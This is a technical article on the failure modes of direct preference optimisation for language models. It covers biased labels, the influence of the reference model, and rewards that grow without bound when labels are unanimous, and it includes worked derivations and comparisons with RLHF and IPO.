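# Failure modes of direct preference optimisation: biased labels, poor reference models and unbounded implicit rewards

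## How direct preference optimisation turns labels into a policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. An annotator, either a person or another language model, reads a prompt with two candidate answers and marks one as better. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented the method as a simpler way to achieve the result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), until then the most successful way of fitting a model to people's preferences. Their experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, practitioners did not find data and settings that worked until the autumn of 2023, and open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then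 popularised the technique. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, named Llama 3 and OLMo among the larger projects that used it. Lambert now describes DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers in a loop with many rounds of feedback.

Direct preference optimisation can fail because of biased labels, a poor reference model, or rewards that grow without limit. All three failures come from the loss function, which is derived from RLHF in a few steps.

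### The pipeline that DPO shortens

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. This distribution is called a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments the model builds text from). That product is tiny for anything longer than a phrase, so the formulas below use natural logarithms.

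RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a pretrained model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from the SFT model and ask annotators to choose. Each choice yields a *preference pair*: a prompt with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). On these pairs the developers fit an *explicit reward model* $r(x,y)$, a separate network that scores one answer at a time, often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Last comes reinforcement learning, typically with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

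$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, a frozen model that is normally the SFT model. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The number $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty for differing from the reference. Without this penalty, a policy could end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers, or kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

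This last phase takes the most compute because training has to generate new text throughout and involves several networks. DPO removes both this phase and the explicit reward model.

### From scores to choices

Fitting a reward model requires some link between scores and choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

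$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose one answer has a reward of 2 and another a reward of 1. Annotators should then pick the first answer about 73 times in 100, because $\sigma(2 - 1) \approx 0.73$. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. The same formula gives the difference in rewards from the annotators' choices. If 80 annotators in 100 prefer the first answer, its reward is higher by $\log(80/20) \approx 1.39$; if 99 do, it is higher by about 4.60. Reward modelling estimates rewards in this way from a whole dataset. The developers choose the network's parameters to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is ordinary logistic regression.

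### Solving the objective on paper

For a single prompt, the KL term and the reward fit under one average, and the RLHF objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[ r(x,y) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ folds everything into one logarithm:

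$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

This is almost a KL divergence between $\pi$ and whatever stands in the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it a proper distribution, and the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, where

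$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, we need only minimise the KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy reweighted by reward.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives optimal probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With $\beta = 10$, they are 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, close to the reference. At $\beta = 0.1$, the answer with a reward of 2 has a probability above 0.999.

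Rafailov and colleagues took this solution from earlier work. Their own step was to read it in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every text the model could produce. But it depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share it, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and drops out:

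$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, the terms $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is 1.03 below the true reward, so the differences between rewards are unchanged.

### The loss

The last formula contains no reward model, only the optimal policy, which is unknown. DPO puts a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Averaged over the dataset, the loss is

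$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The *implicit reward* of an answer $y$ is $\hat r(y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It has the same role as the reward model's score in RLHF. The *reward margin* $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, so the loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$.

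A regrouping that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, use makes the role of the reference easier to see. Define the *log-probability gap* of a policy as $\delta_\pi = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, which is positive when the policy favours the chosen answer. Then

$$m = \beta\,(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\text{ref}}).$$

A few lines of code compute the log-probabilities of both answers under both models, subtract, multiply by $\beta$ and apply the logistic function. Because the reference model never changes, software such as the trainer documented on Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page can compute the reference log-probabilities once, before training begins. During training, the reference policy then amounts to one constant per pair, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$.

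The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability relative to the reference model, so it doesn't determine whether either answer becomes more or less likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 1 if the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 5, but it is also 1 if the chosen answer's falls by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 15. Lambert lists this among the method's risks. According to Hugging Face's documentation, training typically widens the gap by making rejected answers less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely.

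### The gradient and its weight

Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters against its gradient. The derivative of $\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $1 - \sigma(m)$, which equals $\sigma(-m)$, and the frozen reference contributes nothing. For one pair this leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

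The bracket gives the direction: up for the chosen answer, down for the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and it has a plain meaning. It is the probability that the current implicit rewards give to the wrong choice. At a margin of −2 the weight is 0.88, at +2 it is 0.12, and at +5 it is below 0.01, though no finite margin brings it to zero. (In Rafailov and colleagues' paper the gradient in the main text is the one to use; an appendix prints the chosen and rejected answers the wrong way round inside the weight, which would concentrate training on pairs that the model already orders correctly.)

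By default, training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every margin is 0 and every weight is 1/2, even when the reference gives one answer a much higher probability than the other.

The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried an unweighted objective that raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when".

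The parameter $\beta$ scales the step and also fixes how far the log-probabilities must move to produce a given margin. For the implicit rewards to imply a 90 per cent preference, $m$ must reach $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original paper, $\delta_\pi$ must then exceed $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ by 22, so the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. At $\beta = 0.5$, the paper's setting for summarisation, a factor of 81 is enough. A shift of 22 spread over 200 tokens is only 0.11 per token, but a small $\beta$ still lets the policy move very far from the reference before the weight fades.

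### One pair, one update

Another example uses a prompt with three possible answers and $\beta = 0.1$. The policy has one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. The reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.2, the rejected answer 0.5, and a third answer, which no annotator has seen, 0.3.

At the start the policy equals the reference, so both gaps are $\log(0.2/0.5) = -0.916$ and the margin is 0. The loss is therefore $\log 2 = 0.693$ and the weight is 0.5. For this kind of policy, the bracket in the gradient is +1 for the chosen answer's score, −1 for the rejected answer's and 0 for the third. The learning rate here is 5, which suits three parameters; the original paper used one millionth for language models. The update therefore adds 5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the chosen answer's score and subtracts 0.25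 from the rejected answer's.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.200 | 0.271 | +0.031 |
| Rejected | 0.500 | 0.412 | −0.019 |
| Unseen | 0.300 | 0.317 | +0.006 |

The policy's gap is now −0.416. The margin has risen to 0.1 × (−0.416 + 0.916) = 0.05, the loss has dropped to 0.668, and the weight for the next step is 0.488. The policy still gives the rejected answer more probability than the chosen one, even though the margin is positive. Hugging Face's trainer logs the share of pairs with a positive margin as "accuracies", so it would already count this pair as a success. The unseen answer has also gained a little probability because the probabilities must sum to 1. Side effects are harder to predict in a real language model, where all answers share the same parameters and a step that makes one answer more likely can change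 the probabilities of thousands of others.

### The claim of equivalence with RLHF

Rafailov and colleagues claimed that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". They treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards imply the same choice probabilities and the same optimal policy, so it does not matter which of them training finds. Their main theorem is that, if $\beta$ is positive and the reference gives every answer some probability above zero, every family of equivalent rewards has a member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so writing rewards as policies does not exclude any family.

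Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the best policies under RLHF and DPO coincide if the Bradley-Terry model fits the preference data perfectly and the reward in the RLHF objective is the true optimum of the logistic loss. This result is about optima. The proof of the closed form assumes the policy can be any distribution, while a real run trains one network on a finite set of pairs, most of them with only one or a few labels, and is stopped based on the budget or the learning curve.

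The original experiments gave the claim some early support. In the most controlled of them, a GPT-2 model completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could plot reward against KL divergence over 22 training runs with several methods. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference summaries about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's about 57 per cent. The film-review experiment did not test biased labels or a mismatched reference model, because the classifier that scored the results had also produced the labels, and the SFT model that served as the reference had written the answers in the pairs.

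Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes DPO as solving the same constrained objective as RLHF, but Yang and colleagues argue that the two are equivalent only if the reference policy is good enough.

### Where the failures enter

Apart from the policy being trained, the loss on a pair depends on the label marking which answer won, the reference gap $\delta_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$. Labels can be systematically biased, and they do not record the annotator's reason, so if annotators tended to pick the longer answer, a policy can lower the loss by favouring length as readily as by favouring quality. The reference policy's faults can persist because the margin subtracts $\delta_{\text{ref}}$, so a policy that starts with a strong leaning towards the rejected answer can build up a positive margin and keep the leaning. Rewards can grow without bound because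 $\beta$ rescales the margin $m$ without capping it. When every recorded label for a pair favours the same answer, as is bound to happen with a single label, $-\log\sigma(m)$ keeps falling as $m$ grows. Fisch and colleagues point out that $\beta$ can then slow the policy's approach to the extreme but cannot change the limit it approaches.

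## What the proofs say about unanimous preferences

Azar and colleagues extend the equivalence between DPO and RLHF to preferences that the Bradley-Terry model does not fit, provided that some finite reward function minimises the logistic loss. This condition excludes datasets on which the loss keeps falling as some rewards go to plus or minus infinity. The simplest such dataset is a single pair of answers whose labels all agree.

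### One pair without dissent

Suppose that everyone prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$ must then equal 1. The logistic function approaches 1 but never reaches it, so only an infinite difference in reward would fit. Azar and colleagues put that difference into the RLHF solution, in which the optimal policy reweights the reference by $e^{r/\beta}$. The odds of the losing answer are

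$$\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi^*(y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\; e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))/\beta},$$

and they go to zero as the difference grows. Dividing an infinite quantity by $\beta$ leaves it infinite, so the loser's probability is zero whatever $\beta$ is, and whatever the reference policy thought likely.

A stronger penalty keeps the optimal policy near the reference when annotators almost all agree, but not when they are unanimous. If 99 annotators in 100 prefer $y$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by 99 at $\beta = 1$ and by only 1.6 at $\beta = 10$. If all 100 agree, the multiplier is infinite at both settings.

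### The general objective and its unbounded form

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the way RLHF and DPO convert preference probabilities into rewards. They write down a more general objective, ΨPO (for Ψ-preference optimisation), in which the conversion is a free choice:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y')\big)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

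Here $p^*(y \succ y')$ is the true probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the competing answers, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. The solution has the familiar form, with the average of $\Psi$ in the place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi(p^*(y \succ y'))\big]\Big).$$

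RLHF and DPO correspond to setting $\Psi$ to the logit, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the logit of $p^*(y \succ y')$ equals $r(y) - r(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(y)$ minus a constant, so the general objective reduces to the RLHF objective.

The logit stretches differences between preferences near 0 or 100 per cent. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent adds about 0.4 to the logit, and so does a rise from 99 to 99.33 per cent. At 100 per cent, the logit is infinite.

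The KL penalty cannot offset an infinite reward, because the penalty stays finite for any finite coefficient. A policy that always gives the answer $y$ has a KL divergence of $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ from the reference, which is only 0.69 if the reference assigns each of two answers a probability of one half.

### How few labels produce unanimity

Hardly any question about the quality of a text would get the same answer from everyone. But training uses recorded labels, and most pairs have very few. If a fraction $p$ of people prefer one answer, the chance that $m$ independent labels all agree is $p^m + (1-p)^m$. The same expression appears in a proof in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026). The table gives this chance for three levels of true preference.

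| Labels per pair | 60% prefer one answer | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 28% | 52% | 86% |
| 5 | 9% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 11% | 60% |

Azar and colleagues use a case where 80 per cent of people prefer one answer to argue that overfitting could be a substantial problem in practice. Five labels for that pair would all agree about a third of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. With one label per pair, the data look the same whether the public splits 55 to 45 or 99 to 1. When the split is 80 to 20, a single label records the minority's choice one time in five, and the optimum then gives zero probability to the answer most people prefer.

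In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) prove that when all preference probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, DPO's optimum moves towards the reference policy as $\beta$ grows and towards a policy that always gives the best answer as $\beta$ shrinks. When each prompt has two answers and one label, the optimum is independent of the reference policy for every positive $\beta$. They point out that some public preference datasets have this form.

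### When a finite optimum exists

Statisticians studied this problem in sports tournaments and taste tests long before language models existed. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain the condition that Ford published in 1957. The estimated strengths of a set of teams are all finite if and only if the teams cannot be divided into two groups such that the first won every game against the second. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021), which also credits Zermelo's 1929 work, adds that a chain of games linking all the teams is not enough to guarantee finite estimates. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the condition using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every game. A finite optimum exists if and only if every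 team can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

In DPO the teams are the answers to one prompt, since no label compares answers to different prompts. A prompt with two answers and one label fails the condition because the preferred answer never loses. A prompt whose answers an annotator has ranked from best to worst fails for the same reason, however many pairs the developers extract from the ranking. Three answers do meet the condition if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even though each pair is unanimous on its own, and their optimal rewards are equal. Conflict among the labels keeps the rewards finite, and it can arise within a single pair or around a circle like this one.

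Some cases are mixed. Suppose answers $a$ and $b$ have each beaten the other once, and both have beaten $c$. The gap between the rewards of $a$ and $b$ then stays finite (here zero), while the gap between each of them and $c$ grows to infinity. Butler and Whelan, following the literature on logistic regression, call this quasi-complete separation. In complete separation, some assignment of scores puts the winner above the loser in every recorded comparison.

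*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a finite optimal reward by assuming that every true preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. A finite dataset satisfies Ford's condition if every compared pair has at least one label in each direction and the comparisons link all the answers. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations* shows that the probability of this tends to 1 as the number of labels per pair grows. More labels would therefore help, but the limit gives no assurance for datasets with only one label per pair.

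Ford's condition assumes that each answer has its own reward. A language model computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, and if it is too small to fit every label at once, that limit alone would keep some margins finite. Fisch and colleagues argue that models in practice are usually closer to being large enough to fit every label, because they have billions of parameters and far fewer preference pairs to fit.

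### How fast the margin grows

An infinite optimum would do little harm if training never came near it. The speed is easy to work out for one pair and a policy with a separate adjustable score for each answer. Replace the separate updates of gradient descent by a continuous motion, known as gradient flow. The chosen answer's score rises at the rate $\beta\sigma(-m)$ and the rejected answer's falls at the same rate. The margin is $\beta$ times the change in the difference between the scores, so

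$$\frac{dm}{dt} = 2\beta^2\, \sigma(-m), \qquad\text{and from } m = 0: \qquad m + e^m - 1 = 2\beta^2 t.$$

Once $m$ is well above 1, the exponential term dominates and $m \approx \log(2\beta^2 t)$. The margin never stops growing, but each additional unit takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. The loss falls roughly as $1/t$.

The next table applies the formula with $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 5, as in the previous section's one-pair example. The third column gives the change in the log-probability gap, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

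| Margin | Loss | Change in gap | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 10 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 20 | 84 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 50 | about 1,500 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 100 | about 220,000 |

At a margin of 5, the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.0067, and a developer who watched only the loss would think the run had finished. By then the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers has moved by 50 nats, which multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Doubling the margin to 10 lowers the loss by less than 0.007 but moves the gap by another 50 nats.

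Although $\beta$ affects only the speed of the approach, the effect is large enough to matter in practice. By the formula, moving the gap by 50 nats takes a time of $(50\beta + e^{50\beta} - 1)/(2\beta^2)$, which is about 7,600 at $\beta = 0.1$ and $2.6 \times 10^{21}$ at $\beta = 1$. The limit is the same in both cases, but with the larger $\beta$ no training run under gradient flow would get anywhere near it. This is one reason why a higher $\beta$ can keep a real DPO policy close to its reference even though it doesn't affect the optimum.

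Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the corresponding result for whole datasets in logistic regression. A dataset is separable if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. On such data, no finite weights minimise the logistic loss. Over $t$ steps of gradient descent with a small enough step size, the weights grow like $\log t$ while the loss falls like $1/t$. The direction of the weights converges, even more slowly, to the one that maximises the distance between the boundary and the nearest example. The main theorem concerns linear models, so it is only a guide to what may happen when a large network is fine-tuned.

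For an ordinary classifier, this growth is mostly harmless. The predicted class depends only on the sign of a score, so doubling all the weights changes no prediction. Soudry and colleagues argue that continuing to train after the classifier gets every training example right can even improve accuracy on new data. This is much less reassuring for DPO, where the size of the margin also matters because it determines the odds that the model writes one answer rather than the other.

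Soudry and colleagues also stress that their result is specific to gradient descent and changes with adaptive methods such as Adam. Adam divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so the shrinking weight $\sigma(-m)$ need not slow training as much. Language models are normally trained with Adam or similar optimisers, so their margins may grow faster than the table shows.

### What early stopping does, and what it costs

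Stopping a run after a fixed number of steps keeps every margin finite. For the single pair above, the final margin depends on $2\beta^2 t$, so the learning rate and the length of the run together regularise the policy, as $\beta$ alone does in the RLHF objective. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to limit the damage.

Early stopping restricts the policies that training can reach, but DPO's closed form assumes no such restriction. Hu and colleagues prove that, under this kind of restriction, the DPO loss and the RLHF objective can have different optimal policies. In an example with three possible answers, they added the same weight penalty to both objectives. The two solutions were identical without the penalty and moved further apart as it increased. Early stopping thus prevents the degenerate solution, but the proof that DPO solves the RLHF problem no longer applies.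 Hu and colleagues accept that DPO often works well, and conclude that its success needs some explanation other than the equivalence.

RLHF has the same problem. Its explicit reward model minimises the same logistic loss on the same labels, so its optimal rewards are infinite on the same pairs. Azar and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute RLHF's greater robustness to underfitting. They argue that in practice the reward model stops short of infinite values, partly because developers regularise it, so the policy trains against finite rewards and the penalty still has some effect. This explanation depends on how people train reward models, since nothing in the RLHF objective ensures that the rewards stay finite.

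The arithmetic supports the objection. If training stops when the reward model scores two answers 2 apart, the optimal RLHF policy at $\beta = 0.1$ moves the log-probability gap between them by 20 nats, the same amount as a DPO policy stopped at a margin of 2. RLHF does let developers stop training the reward model when its accuracy on held-out pairs is best and choose $\beta$ afterwards, while a single DPO run fixes both. But this only makes tuning easier, and a careless developer could overfit the reward model too.

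Fisch and colleagues make the stronger claim that any explicit reward model with real-valued outputs implies preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 and so avoids the degenerate optimum. But the same is true of a DPO policy at every step of training, since its parameters are also finite. Fisch and colleagues' method, reward model distillation, trains the policy so that its implicit reward margins match the differences between the reward model's scores. This gives policy training a finite target, but the target's size still depends on when reward model training stopped.

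*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a separate argument for two-stage RLHF that does not rest on underfitting. It assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds with finite rewards and that the policy network cannot represent every policy. Under these assumptions, DPO finds the nearest implicit reward that the network can express, where "nearest" depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. The resulting policy can reverse some preferences or earn a lower average reward than the model it started from. According to the paper, two-stage RLHF can never lower the average reward.

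### Identity preference optimisation

Azar and colleagues propose replacing the logit with a bounded function. The simplest choice is the identity, $\Psi(q) = q$, which gives identity preference optimisation (IPO) its name. The reward of an answer becomes $p^*(y \succ \mu)$, the chance that it beats an answer drawn from $\mu$. Two rewards cannot differ by more than 1, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy even when every preference is unanimous.

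Taking logarithms of the optimal policy for two answers and subtracting, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

$$m^*(y, y') = p^*(y \succ \mu) - p^*(y' \succ \mu),$$

where $m^*$ is the optimal policy's reward margin between $y$ and $y'$. DPO would now insert the margin into the Bradley-Terry model. IPO instead penalises the squared error in this equation, averaged over pairs in which both answers come independently from $\mu$:

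$$\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \mu}\Big[\big(m(y,y') - p^*(y \succ \mu) + p^*(y' \succ \mu)\big)^2\Big].$$

The two win rates are unknown, but Azar and colleagues prove that replacing their difference with a single label $I$, equal to 1 if $y$ wins the comparison and 0 if it loses, changes the loss only by a constant. The proof relies on the two answers coming from the same distribution and on the margin being a function of $y$ minus the same function of $y'$.

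Each record in the dataset then contributes twice, once in each order. With the chosen answer first, the margin is $m$ and the label is 1. With the rejected answer first, the margin is $-m$ and the label is 0. The average of the two squared errors is

$$\tfrac12\big[(m - 1)^2 + m^2\big] = \big(m - \tfrac12\big)^2 + \tfrac14.$$

IPO therefore regresses every margin to 1/2. Azar and colleagues divide the margin by $\beta$, so their target is $1/(2\beta)$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is a change of 5 nats in the log-probability gap. Once a margin passes 1/2, the gradient changes sign and training brings the margin back down, whereas the gradient of the DPO loss never changes sign.

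For two answers, a uniform reference and a unanimous preference, the IPO optimum gives the preferred answer a probability of $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$. The 0.5 is the difference between the two answers' probabilities of beating a random draw from $\mu$. The preferred answer's is 0.75, because half the time the draw is that same answer, which counts as half a win, and the other answer's is 0.25. The IPO optimum therefore gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.51 at $\beta = 10$, 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.993 at $\beta = 0.1$, while DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 in all three cases. IPO restores developers' control over the distance from the reference, but a small $\beta$ can still produce an almost deterministic policy.

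Azar and colleagues' simulations with three and four answers show the same contrast. Hu and colleagues prove that IPO still interpolates between the reference and the preferred answer when labels are unanimous. IPO is also easier to analyse. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses an explicit formula for IPO's optimum, but it can generally characterise DPO's optimum only through an equation that the policy must satisfy.

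The fixed target has its own drawbacks. With one label per pair, IPO sets the same margin for a narrow preference as for an overwhelming one. Fisch and colleagues also found that adding a label that favours one response over another can shrink the first response's lead. Suppose that one label favours $b$ over $a$ and another favours $c$ over $b$. IPO can meet both targets of 1/2 exactly, which puts $c$ ahead of $a$ by a margin of 1. A third label that favours $c$ over $a$ also has a target of 1/2, and the best compromise among the three reduces the lead of $c$ over $a$ to 2/3.

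### Probability on answers outside the data

The DPO loss also leaves the combined probability of the two answers in a pair undetermined, a problem Fisch and colleagues examine. They assume that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each answer. Their Proposition 1 generalises the unanimity argument by showing that, for any $\beta > 0$, the ratio of chosen to rejected probability, relative to the reference, is infinite for every pair in the data at every global minimum of the loss.

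Corollary 1 then shows that a policy is a global minimum if and only if it gives every rejected answer zero probability and every chosen answer a probability above zero. (Strictly, these minima are limits, since a policy with finite scores never gives an answer exactly zero probability.) For example, a prompt might have a chosen answer, a rejected answer and a third answer that appears nowhere in the data. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.999, 0 and 0.001 is a global minimum, but so is one that gives them 0.000001, 0 and 0.999999 and therefore almost never produces the answer that the annotators chose.

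The corollary identifies the policies that minimise the loss, but training might never reach the bad ones. In the setting Fisch and colleagues assume, it would avoid them. With one score per answer, as in the earlier one-pair example, training never raises the third answer's score, so in the limit the chosen answer gets all the probability. Training can reach a minimum that gives the chosen answers little probability only if it also raises the scores of other text, which can happen when answers share parameters.

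Fisch and colleagues demonstrate this with a bag-of-words model, which draws each word of an answer independently from one distribution over the vocabulary. The model has one score $\theta_i$ per word, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its words' scores minus a normalising term. For two answers of equal length, the DPO gradient always points along $\Delta$, the word counts of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, so words that appear equally often in both answers cancel out. Starting from $\theta = 0$, training leads to $\theta = \tau\Delta$, where $\tau$ grows with every step.

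Suppose the chosen answer is "the soup is good", the rejected answer is "the soup is bad", and the vocabulary consists of these five words. Training raises the score of "good", lowers the score of "bad" and leaves the other three unchanged. With a uniform reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, the probabilities change as follows.

| $\tau$ | Margin | "the soup is good" | "good good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
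| 0 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0020 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.0006 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0000003 | 0.92 |

At a margin of only 1, the chosen sentence has lost nearly all its probability and the model repeats one word. Fisch and colleagues prove that, in general, an upper bound on the chosen answer's probability never rises during training, and that probability shifts towards strings made up entirely of the word with the largest surplus in the chosen answer. The probability itself can still rise below that bound, and in this example it goes up a little before it collapses.

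The damage happens fastest when the two answers are nearly identical, because the update doesn't make most of the chosen answer's words more likely. This complicates early stopping, since a run short enough to protect pairs with nearly identical answers may underfit pairs whose answers differ widely.

A bag-of-words model ignores context, so it does not penalise repeating one word. The proof does not apply to language models, which predict each token from the text before it, but it does show that shared parameters can turn the harmless limit into a harmful one. Researchers have also measured likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of chosen answers, in real language models.

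### Why a finite margin is not enough

IPO's squared loss depends on the same difference between two implicit rewards as DPO's loss. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, object that neither method controls the probabilities themselves. Multiplying the policy's probability for both answers in a pair by the same number leaves both losses unchanged. Unless other comparisons determine the probabilities, which Jiang and colleagues think almost never happens, the optimum is not unique and the KL penalty fails.

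IPO prevents infinite margins, but it does not control how much probability the policy gives to answers outside the preference data. In their appendix, Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum when the distribution $\mu$ covers every answer that the reference policy can produce. They also give a counterexample with three answers, a uniform reference, and comparisons between the first two only. If the first always wins and $\beta = 1$, IPO fixes the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's at $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. Up to rounding, probabilities of 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33 satisfy this, and so do 0.006, 0.004 and 0.99. Preference data for language models contain a handful of answers per prompt out of a practically unlimited number, so the counterexample is much closer to practice than the theorem.

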